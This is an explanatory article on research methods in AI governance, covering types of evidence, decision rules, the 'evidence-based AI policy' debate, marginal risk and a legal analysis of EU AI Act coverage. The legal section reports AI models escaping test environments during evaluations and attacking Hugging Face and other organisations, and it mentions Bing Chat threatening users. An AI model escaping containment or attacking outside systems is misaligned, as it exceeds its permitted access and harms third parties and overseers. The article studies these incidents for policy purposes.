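# Research Methods and Quality Standards in AI Governance Research

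## What AI governance research is and who produces it

AI governance research is research meant to inform the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Its subjects range from a company's own rules for releasing a product to treaties between states, and its authors come from law, political science, economics, computer science, philosophy and many other fields. Some of them call it "AI policy". In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Brundage (2024) uses that term for both the study and the practice of making authoritative decisions about AI, in government or in private organisations, and divides the work into research, implementation and engagement with outside parties. One team may do all three, so a document that looks like research can also be intended to influence a negotiation.

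Rules about computing power give a fair idea of the range of AI governance research. Several laws identify the largest AI models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models above 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

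A legal analyst looking at such a threshold asks whether the statute lets the agency lower it without a new vote. Someone compiling a dataset counts how many models released this year crossed it. An interviewer asks employees how their company counts the computation used in failed runs. A researcher surveying experts might ask for the probability, in percent, that a model below the threshold will give a novice useful help with a biological weapon before 2029. Wargame organisers test how a ministry responds when a foreign firm releases a strong model just under the threshold. An engineer writing a technical feasibility study asks whether an inspector could check a company's figure from its chip records. Someone writing a policy memo has to advise one minister, within days, whether to back an amendment.

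### Five kinds of claim in one recommendation

Many reports end in a recommendation, and a recommendation bundles together claims that need quite different evidence. Here is an invented one:

> Parliament should lower the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. Most leading models released this year fell below the current threshold. Requiring companies to report safety tests makes them find dangerous faults sooner. By 2028 the current rule will cover only a handful of the strongest models. The regulator can check companies' figures with its current staff. Earlier warning is worth the extra paperwork.

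The claim that most leading models fell below the line is descriptive, meaning that it states how things are or were. Supporting it would require a list of models, a stated test for "leading" and a source for each compute figure. Such sources are hard to find because developers usually keep these figures secret. As an exception, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter under a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" allows for the strongest models having taken more. The figure also can't be applied to other companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company cannot see its rivals' data and believes its own training is more efficient,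 according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The sentence about finding faults sooner makes a causal claim. It compares a world with the duty to a world without it, and nobody can observe both. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) shows why data alone will not settle such a claim. Among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. An analyst who adjusts for birth weight may therefore conclude that smoking protects these babies. The mistake is adjusting for birth weight, which smoking itself affects, and the analyst can recognize it only by knowing how the causes are related.

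Fault reports can mislead in a similar way. If a regulator receives 20 reports, companies might have had 40 faults and reported half of them, or had 200 and reported a tenth. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that if two states of the world would produce the same distribution of data but call for different answers, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however much of that data it gets. The regulator needs another kind of evidence, such as an audit of a random sample of companies. Good support for the causal claim might be a comparison of similar companies that are and aren't covered by the law, with dates for when each found its faults and a reason to think the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike.

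A claim about what the rule will cover by 2028 is a predictive claim. Kumar and Manning, for example, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of that year. A forecast is more credible if it has a stated method, a range, a clear test of whether it came true and, best of all, a record of earlier forecasts that did. Their forecast rests partly on estimates of training compute, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. If that error is common, the forecast may be too high as well. Even an accurate forecast is not enough to choose a policy. Hernán and colleagues note that a past hospital stay may help predict which heart patients will die, but closing hospitals would not reduce deaths.

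The claim that the regulator can check the figures with its present staff is a claim about feasibility. It could be supported by a trial on real records, an estimate of the cost, hours and error rates, or the experience of an agency that already does something similar. Feasibility also depends on law and politics, because the regulator needs the power to demand the records and the proposal needs enough votes to pass. The claim fails if any one of these requirements isn't met.

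Last, "worth the extra paperwork" is a normative claim, a judgement about what matters and how much. Evidence can inform it by showing who gains and who loses, but data alone cannot settle it. In Sosa and Betancourt's terms, an analysis needs a loss function, a rule for how bad each kind of error would be, and computing power cannot supply one. An author supports the judgement with reasons that readers can inspect, including whose interests count, how the author weighs a small chance of great harm against a burden that is certain, and whether the author would accept the same weighing in other cases. Authors often leave the judgement unstated when they expect their readers to share it.

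Strength in one claim does not spread to the others. A perfect count of models is no evidence at all that reporting duties work.

### The field's own account of itself

The broadest attempt by someone in the field to map this research is *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, a research nonprofit. It focuses mainly on future AI systems and their largest effects, but it covers a wide range of work and sorts it into three lines of research.

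Problem-clarifying research examines how fast AI may develop, what could go wrong, who is likely to build it and with which inputs, and the current state of law and public opinion. Maas also includes here work that draws lessons from theory, models and history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic review of papers that use nuclear technology as a guide for AI, is an example. Option-identifying research maps the actors who could shape AI, the tools each holds (such as export controls or liability law) and how others might influence them. Prescriptive research sets priorities and makes proposals. Problem-clarifying research relies mostly on descriptive, causal and predictive claims, while claims about feasibility become prominent in option-identifying research. Prescriptive papers need all of these and a normative claim, so they are the hardest to support fully.

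Maas writes that the field faces "a lack of internal and external clarity" over its research programmes. Maas estimates that the review captures "at best ~70%" of the work on many questions, and probably less, because much of the important material is unpublished. This figure can only be a guess, since it depends on how much work Maas could not find. Maas also found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals.

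The field's vocabulary is also inconsistent. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a companion report from the same institute, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. "Frontier AI" has at least three working definitions: models above some amount of training compute, models close to or beyond the best existing ones, and models with particular dangerous abilities. Two papers on "frontier AI regulation" may therefore be about different models.

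Later surveys repeat the complaint. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) still found no systematic synthesis across the field's domains, and *The Moral Check* (2026) refers to "fractured disciplinary silos". People who write reviews have a reason to say that a good one is missing, so these remarks are weaker evidence than the count of definitions.

### Who produces the research, and in what form

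An article appears in an academic journal or conference after peer review, in which outside experts assess the manuscript. A preprint, such as Kumar and Manning's forecast, is a research paper made public before or without peer review. A working paper is a draft that its authors circulate for comment, often in a numbered series. A report is longer and is published under an organisation's name, sometimes after internal review. A brief gives an official the main points in a few pages. A public comment is a written submission to an agency that has asked for views on a proposed rule.

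Reports, briefs and working papers make up most of the grey literature, meaning work published outside academic journals and conferences. Maas's review, for example, is the fourth of the institute's AI Foundations Reports, according to its title page. The forum post that announced it, *Three new reports*, also links to a copy on SSRN, a preprint server, so a reader may come across the same source twice.

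The usual pattern, with many exceptions, is this:

| Producer | Usual outputs | Main readers | What sets the deadline | What the author gains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Articles, preprints, working papers | Other scholars | Journals, conferences, the academic year | Originality and citations |
| Independent institutes | Reports, preprints, briefs | Officials, companies, researchers | Grants and policy openings | Influence on decisions, renewed funding |
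| General think tanks | Reports, briefs | Legislators, officials, journalists | The legislative calendar and the news | Access, press coverage, commissions |
| Advocacy groups | Briefs, public comments | Legislators, supporters, the press | Votes and consultations | Progress towards a declared aim |
| Company policy teams | Public comments, reports, preprints | Regulators, customers, the public | Product launches and consultations | The company's interests and standing |
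| Government bodies | Official reports, guidance, working papers | Ministers, regulators, companies | Statutory dates and ministers' requests | Fulfilling a mandate |

80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI policy and strategy research* has examples of most types. The Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI are independent research nonprofits, the RAND Corporation is a general think tank, the Secure AI Project advocates for safety laws, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for the government. The types overlap. For example, the guide's list of think tanks includes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which is part of Georgetown University. Some work comes from training programmes. Schwab, Machado and colleagues wrote *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) in a summer cohort.

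Researchers with more inside access tend to have less independence. Brundage, drawing on time at OpenAI, at universities and in government, observes that people inside companies and government see the newest systems and decisions first. But they have less freedom to choose topics and publish, because readers may take a paper as their employer's official position, and company staff in particular struggle to be seen as neutral. Academics and civil society groups look more impartial but have less money, computing power and inside information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders cannot yet produce such figures or easily check them, though the company says it plans to give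 outside evaluators access.

A company can take a position that doesn't serve its narrow interest. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, IT之家 reported. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving, but it is not evidence that the lower threshold would work.

Think tanks have few pure research posts, and most of their jobs include tasks such as management and fundraising, according to Smart Thinking's *Moving from academia to think tanks*. Their readership often depends on whether the press covers a study, according to the guide *Career advice for policy researchers*. This rewards findings that fit in a headline. University researchers also struggle to reach officials. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) examined two American schemes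 that bring researchers and policymakers together and concluded that simpler writing is not enough without working relationships.

Brundage finds many papers unhelpful because they come too early, when they are too abstract to inform anyone's decision, or too late, after the decision has been made. CSET's work on export controls for AI hardware was better timed. According to 80,000 Hours, CSET began studying the subject in 2019, when few policymakers cared about it, and its researchers were ready to testify when Congress wanted advice. 80,000 Hours also reports experts' warnings that much AI governance research may prove useless, and that even after a law passes, it is hard to know whether a given study made any difference.

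### Validity, reliability and triangulation

Validity is the degree to which a measure or study captures what it claims to capture. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for that. Epoch AI defends compute as a useful proxy for capability. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that the proxy may be unstable and cites American export rules from the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed. Officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up. Kaplan's disclosure adds to the doubt, since some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ operations were among those that advanced the frontier. Compute can be a useful indicator of capability across thousands of models and still be a poor one at the specific threshold a law sets.

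Other measures also have gaps. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In Kaplan's view, it is an excellent research tool, but it does not capture what the model learns in the second stage, including much of its skill at writing code and solving science problems.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement or coding gives the same answer. Four researchers gathered the material for Schwab and colleagues' comparison of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions. If one would classify a government's guidelines as "binding" and another as "voluntary", the comparison partly reflects who read which country's documents. To limit this, the team used a codebook, a written set of instructions for sorting each document. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, two people can calculate the same figure for a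 model's training compute without learning anything about whether the model is dangerous.

Triangulation means checking a claim against independent sources or methods. Schwab and colleagues did some of this when they asked outside contributors to verify the findings for individual jurisdictions. To check a compute figure, a researcher might compare the developer's own number with an estimate from chip purchases and another from the data centre's electricity use. Independence matters because estimates that rely on the same guess about chip numbers can agree closely and all be wrong. Maas describes the same problem, under the name "deference cycles", among people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive. A few people's views shape many others', so many researchers seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

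## How much evidence a policy question needs

Before choosing a method, a researcher has to decide how strong the evidence must be to support a recommendation. That depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. A ban on a type of AI model needs stronger support than a requirement that its developer fill in a form. Time matters too, because someone with a memo due tomorrow can use only existing evidence.

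### A rule for deciding whether to act

One simple rule is to act if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

> probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of acting

The first two terms together give the expected loss. According to *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk similarly, as a combination of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of its consequences.

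Suppose there is a 2% chance that hackers using AI will cause a $50bn blackout within ten years. A government could require security tests of AI models. The tests would cost $0.2bn and prevent 30% of the expected loss. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $50bn × 0.3 = $0.3bn, or $0.1bn more than the cost.

Dividing the cost by the other two terms gives the break-even probability: $0.2bn ÷ ($50bn × 0.3), or about 1.3%. The researcher doesn't need to establish that the probability is exactly 2%, only that it is above 1.3%. Even that may be hard. If credible estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the rule gives opposite answers at the two ends:

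| Probability of the loss | Benefit of the tests | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.015bn | −$0.185bn |
| 1.3% | $0.2bn | 0 |
| 2% | $0.3bn | $0.1bn |
| 5% | $0.75bn | $0.55bn |

The other terms need as much scrutiny as the probability. If the tests prevent only 15% of the loss, the break-even probability doubles to 2.7%, and a 2% risk no longer justifies the tests.

### When more research is worth the delay

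More research can improve the decision only if the result could change it. If the estimates ran from 2% to 5%, all of them would support the tests, so narrowing the range would not help the minister. Narrowing a range from 0.1% to 5% could help, because that range includes the break-even point.

To put a value on a study, suppose that the true probability is either 0.1% or 5%. If the average is 2%, the higher figure has a 39% chance of being right and the lower figure a 61% chance. After a perfect study, the government could skip the tests if the lower figure is right, which would save $0.185bn. The study is therefore worth about $0.113bn on average, before subtracting its own cost and the cost of waiting.

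If the danger is spread evenly over the ten years, a one-year wait gives up a tenth of the protection. That loses $0.075bn if the higher figure is right, or about $0.029bn on average. A perfect one-year study is worth commissioning if it costs less than about $0.084bn. Even a free four-year study would not be worth the wait, because the delay alone would cost $0.116bn. The one-year study would not be worth the wait either if half of the danger fell in the first year, because the delay would then cost about $0.145bn. Real studies are imperfect, so they justify less delay than this.

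### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't distinguish between mistakes a government can undo and mistakes it can't. Lawmakers can repeal a testing requirement. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Irreversible harm is a reason to act earlier than the rule suggests, but regulation can also do lasting damage, for example by driving small companies out of business.

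The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. A blackout might mostly hurt people who gain nothing from AI, while developers and their customers pay for testing. The $50bn figure also depends on disputed value judgements, such as how many dollars to assign to a death.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions and for harms that nobody can quantify. Some industries set limits on risk instead. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In another technique, robust decision making, analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that performs acceptably in most of them. They don't have to rely on a single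 probability, but they still have to choose the futures and decide what is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues say that these decision techniques remain largely untested for advanced AI.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Almost everyone in AI governance wants policy to use evidence, but they disagree about what to do while evidence is scarce. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted a high standard of evidence about risks before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements and argue that such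 a standard can be dangerous.

The case for a high standard of evidence starts from the harm misdirected rules can do and the poor state of existing evidence. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there was very little evidence on something as basic as what people use AI models for. Besides producing more studies, someone has to judge which ones are credible, combine them and establish where experts agree.

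Bommasani points to public health, where reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start high and observational studies low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or a poor match between the studies and the question, and can raise it for a very large effect. How strongly to recommend a treatment is a separate judgement that also depends on harms, costs and patients' values.

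That separation matters for AI because most evidence about unprecedented harms would probably rate low or very low. A GRADE panel would downgrade a trial in which novices try laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, for example, because a laboratory task is not an attack. But a panel can recommend action on weak evidence, such as when patients may die and the treatment is fairly safe, so using GRADE wouldn't commit AI policymakers to waiting for strong evidence.

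Bommasani favours the International Scientific Report on AI as a model for combining evidence. Its 96 experts select sources by originality, impact and transparency, and do not require peer review. Bommasani's model for reaching consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors discuss disagreements instead of voting on them and describe remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods.

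Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but their main premise is that the existing evidence is skewed, so policymakers who rely on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may keep subtler biases that are harder to detect. An unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. Engineers neglected warnings before the space shuttle Challenger's tenth flight, which ended in disaster, partly because the first nine had succeeded.

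Casper and colleagues also argue that demanding more evidence can serve an industry that wants delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel interests later made similar arguments about the climate. On AI, Casper and colleagues object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but does not name them.

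Supporters of a high standard have a good reply to the tobacco example. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was resisting strong evidence, and following that evidence would have meant acting sooner. An author's company ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. A high standard doesn't require inaction either. The 2024 article also called for a registry, model testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and a plan that sets out in advance which policies would suit which conditions. Casper and colleagues answer that the article's milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them, and that it gives regulators no specific role in gathering the evidence.

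"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. The paper proposes fifteen process goals, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they would produce evidence. It calls the cost of some unnecessary registration paperwork negligible but doesn't estimate it, and requirements such as outside risk assessments could cost much more.

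The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want governments to help produce evidence, and both accept that costly restrictions need more evidence than cheap disclosure rules. The decision rule gives the same result. A reporting duty that cost $1m and prevented only 3% of the $50bn loss would break even if the probability of that loss were 0.07%, which is below the lowest estimate in the example.

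It is hard to decide whether to impose a costly restriction to address a grave risk when research cannot resolve the uncertainty about that risk in time. The 2024 article's standard favours waiting in such cases. Casper and colleagues accept limited understanding as a legitimate, but not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules.

### Marginal risk as a standard of evidence

Some people in this debate want evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk that an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If a model's release raises the chance of a blackout from 1% to 1.2%, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk "the critical question" about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues report that Martin Casado,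 a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until policymakers understand the marginal risks.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* turns the idea into six steps. The analyst names the threat and likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Email filters, for example, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so AI may add less risk than it first appears to. But people can adapt an open model to make sexual images of a specific person, which the paper treats as a new risk.

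By the paper's count, four of seven earlier studies of misuse gave no evidence of marginal risk. There may still have been some risk, and the studies may have been right about what they did examine. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called an MIT study of open models "a cautionary tale" because it made no comparison with closed models or web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

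Critics object mainly to the choice of baseline. Suppose ten releases each raise the chance of the $50bn blackout by 0.2 points. Each increase over the previous release is well below the 1.3% at which the security tests pay for themselves. But the total increase over the world before all ten is 2 points, so tests covering all of them would be worth their cost. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

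A baseline that includes competitors' products raises further problems. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. A company might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. To justify this, it would have to assess the rival's model and safeguards and show that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies often lack the information to do so. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the total even if it is no worse than the first.

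OpenAI says in its policy that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do consider marginal risk sensible in general, and easier to measure than total risk.

Some risks have no natural baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then estimates how much risk the models add. This works for cyberattacks, which people carried out long before chatbots existed, but it does not apply in the same way to scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system.

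A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, also makes the moral objection that a laboratory that might start a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. A commenter corrected the post's arithmetic with a hypothetical case that shows how little a marginal figure can reveal. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a deadly AI system, and the first such system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, or acting against human interests. The total risk of catastrophe is about 89%, but the third developer adds less than 3 percentage points.

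A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by naming the baseline, giving its date and reporting the total risk alongside the marginal risk. The marginal figure helps readers judge what one release or rule would change, but not whether the total risk is tolerable.

### Stories, models and the meaning of "evidence"

In January 2026 the dispute reached the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* accused people who expect very capable AI soon of offering hardly any evidence. One target was *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario backed by forecasting models. The post argues that a story can persuade because each event seems to follow from the last, but someone else can always write one with a different ending. It argues that forecasting models built for the occasion can also hide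 guesses, and compares them with city politicians' budgets for railway projects, in which supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions until they get the total they want.

The post also criticises "evidence mismatch", which is using evidence for one claim to support another. Its example is a benchmark that the nonprofit METR uses to measure the length of the software tasks AI models can complete. According to the post, progress on this benchmark is no evidence of progress in other fields, or even in real programming work. The general warning is sound, but the claim about METR's benchmark is too strong.

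One commenter on the post replied that METR's work is evidence, even if it isn't strong or definitive, and asked for a neutral test of what counts as evidence. Critics often point to missing peer review, but peer-reviewed findings also fail to replicate. The commenter argued that policymakers should weigh all the available information, including limited evidence, because keeping the status quo is also a decision. The post's author replied that studies don't need peer review but should withstand scrutiny and replication. Without some minimum standard, the author added, creationists could cite the complexity of life as "limited evidence" and demand action on it.

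Another participant defended institutions, arguing that reviewers at a good journal would probably have insisted that *AI 2027* state plainly that its conclusions rested on personal judgement. A further reply raised the "optimiser's curse", which means that someone who picks the most promising of many uncertain options has probably picked one with an inflated estimate. The commenter who had asked for a neutral test agreed that uncertain estimates need discounting, but noted that an uncertain option can still be the better choice. For example, an investment likely to return between 0% and 10% may be better than one likely to return between 1% and 2%.

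Neither side settled on a test, but there is one in probability theory. An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Suppose an official gives the blackout a 1% chance, then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the blackout is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99 and the probability to about 2.9%, so modest evidence is enough to move the estimate past the 1.3% break-even point. A vivid story that was equally likely to be written in either case would leave the probability at 1%. People will still disagree about how likely a result is under each assumption, but they can state their estimates and argue about them.

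## Legal and institutional analysis

Arguments about new AI rules often depend on what existing law requires. Researchers use doctrinal analysis to try to establish those requirements from legal texts and court decisions. They use institutional analysis to examine how agencies, treaties and other arrangements have worked in practice, and whether similar ones would work for AI. In both kinds of analysis, a determined author can usually find something to quote for either side, so much of the skill lies in treating the other side fairly.

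### Doctrinal analysis: does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

A doctrinal analyst defines the question and the jurisdiction, finds the governing text, interprets it by the rules that courts there accept, applies any precedent, sets out the best contrary reading and states a level of confidence. The EU's AI Act, which exempts some research and testing, raises a current question for this kind of analysis. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents.

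"Is this legal under the AI Act?" is too broad a question. Whether the Act applies is separate from whether a company breached a duty under it, and both are separate from whether OpenAI broke California's computer crime law or a state incident-reporting law. The question also needs to specify the facts. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A workable question is therefore whether the research exemption put OpenAI's test of an unreleased model outside the Act on the day of the break-in.

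The governing text is Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. Legislators amended the Act that same month, and the consolidated version that Andrš links to is dated 27 July, so the analyst has to check which wording was in force on the day. The amendment left paragraph 8, the important one here, unchanged but revised paragraph 7, and the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act still has the old wording.

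Paragraph 6 excludes AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real world conditions.

EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose. The context includes the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a preprint from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can clarify an article but cannot override it.

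Paragraph 6 is the weaker defence. The word "sole" rules out a model with a second purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which gets only the protection of paragraph 8. Testing a future product's ability to hack looks product-oriented. OpenAI could reply that an internal-only research model was never going to be a product, so records of why the company built it would matter.

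Paragraph 8 gives the company a much better argument. A cybersecurity evaluation is testing, "any" is a broad word, and OpenAI had not released the model. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model. The limit on real-world testing may not help the regulator. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An escape from a test meant to be contained does not fit that description well.

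The testing exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and both sound like deliberate acts. The best contrary reading relies on the exemption's purpose, because the reason for exempting laboratory testing disappears once agents attack someone else's computers. But Article 2(8) does not list such an attack as something that ends the exemption.

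Another argument is that the company's own use of the model is enough for the Act to apply. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 adds that when a company builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Pistillo points out that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The argument is fairly strong if OpenAI's European staff were already using the model in their work, but weak if OpenAI had only tested it, and outsiders may not know which was the case. Apollo Research's summary of the memo puts activity before any deployment, internal or external, outside the Act.

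A further argument relies on the duty of companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that this duty runs "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The duty could therefore cover tests run before a model's release. If the company never releases the model, however, the argument assumes that the Act covers the model at all, which is the point in dispute.

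There is no legal precedent for the case covered in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which the article presents as the first of its kind. An analyst can use rulings on related questions, such as the weight of recitals, but should not present a regulator's view as if a court had adopted it.

The Commission's view has become clearer, though it is not a formal interpretation. In early September it told the legal news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on a May incident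 in which its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. That position implies the Act covers at least some escapes.

In October an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a more direct answer, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

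Other lawyers are divided too. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers to its questions. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

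An honest conclusion gives a separate confidence level for each point. Paragraph 6 probably does not protect the test; the chance that it does seems to be at most 10%. Paragraph 8 very probably covers a test that stays contained, if nobody has started using the model for other work. The Court of Justice seems slightly more likely than not, perhaps 60%, to find a way of applying the Act to the break-in, because the Court gives weight to a law's purpose. These figures are judgements that new facts should change. Proof that European staff already used the model would raise the 60% figure, and proof that the model had never left evaluation would lower it.

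### How legal conclusions age: the end of Chevron deference

A legal conclusion can become outdated when the law it rests on changes. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024), a post for the Institute for Law & AI, was written in May 2024, when the US Supreme Court was about to decide a case that could end Chevron deference. Under this 1984 doctrine, courts accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if the interpretation was reasonable. For example, the Department of Energy had set standards for motors of up to 3 horsepower under a law on "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but the court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards. Without Chevron, the court would have had to decide which reading was best.

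Bullock expected challenges to agency rules to succeed more often if the doctrine were overturned. AI rules looked especially vulnerable, partly because agencies would have to base many of them on old laws. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices rests on wording from 1938. Bullock advised legislators to give agencies discretion explicitly, for example by letting the Department of Commerce define "frontier model".

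In June 2024 the Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Bullock's account of what would remain after such a ruling has held up well. Courts still give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning merits, an older approach that *After Chevron*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes. Agencies keep the powers Congress delegated to them, as JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* notes, so the drafting advice is still useful. The post did not discuss what would happen to earlier rulings based on Chevron. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* reports that they remained in effect.

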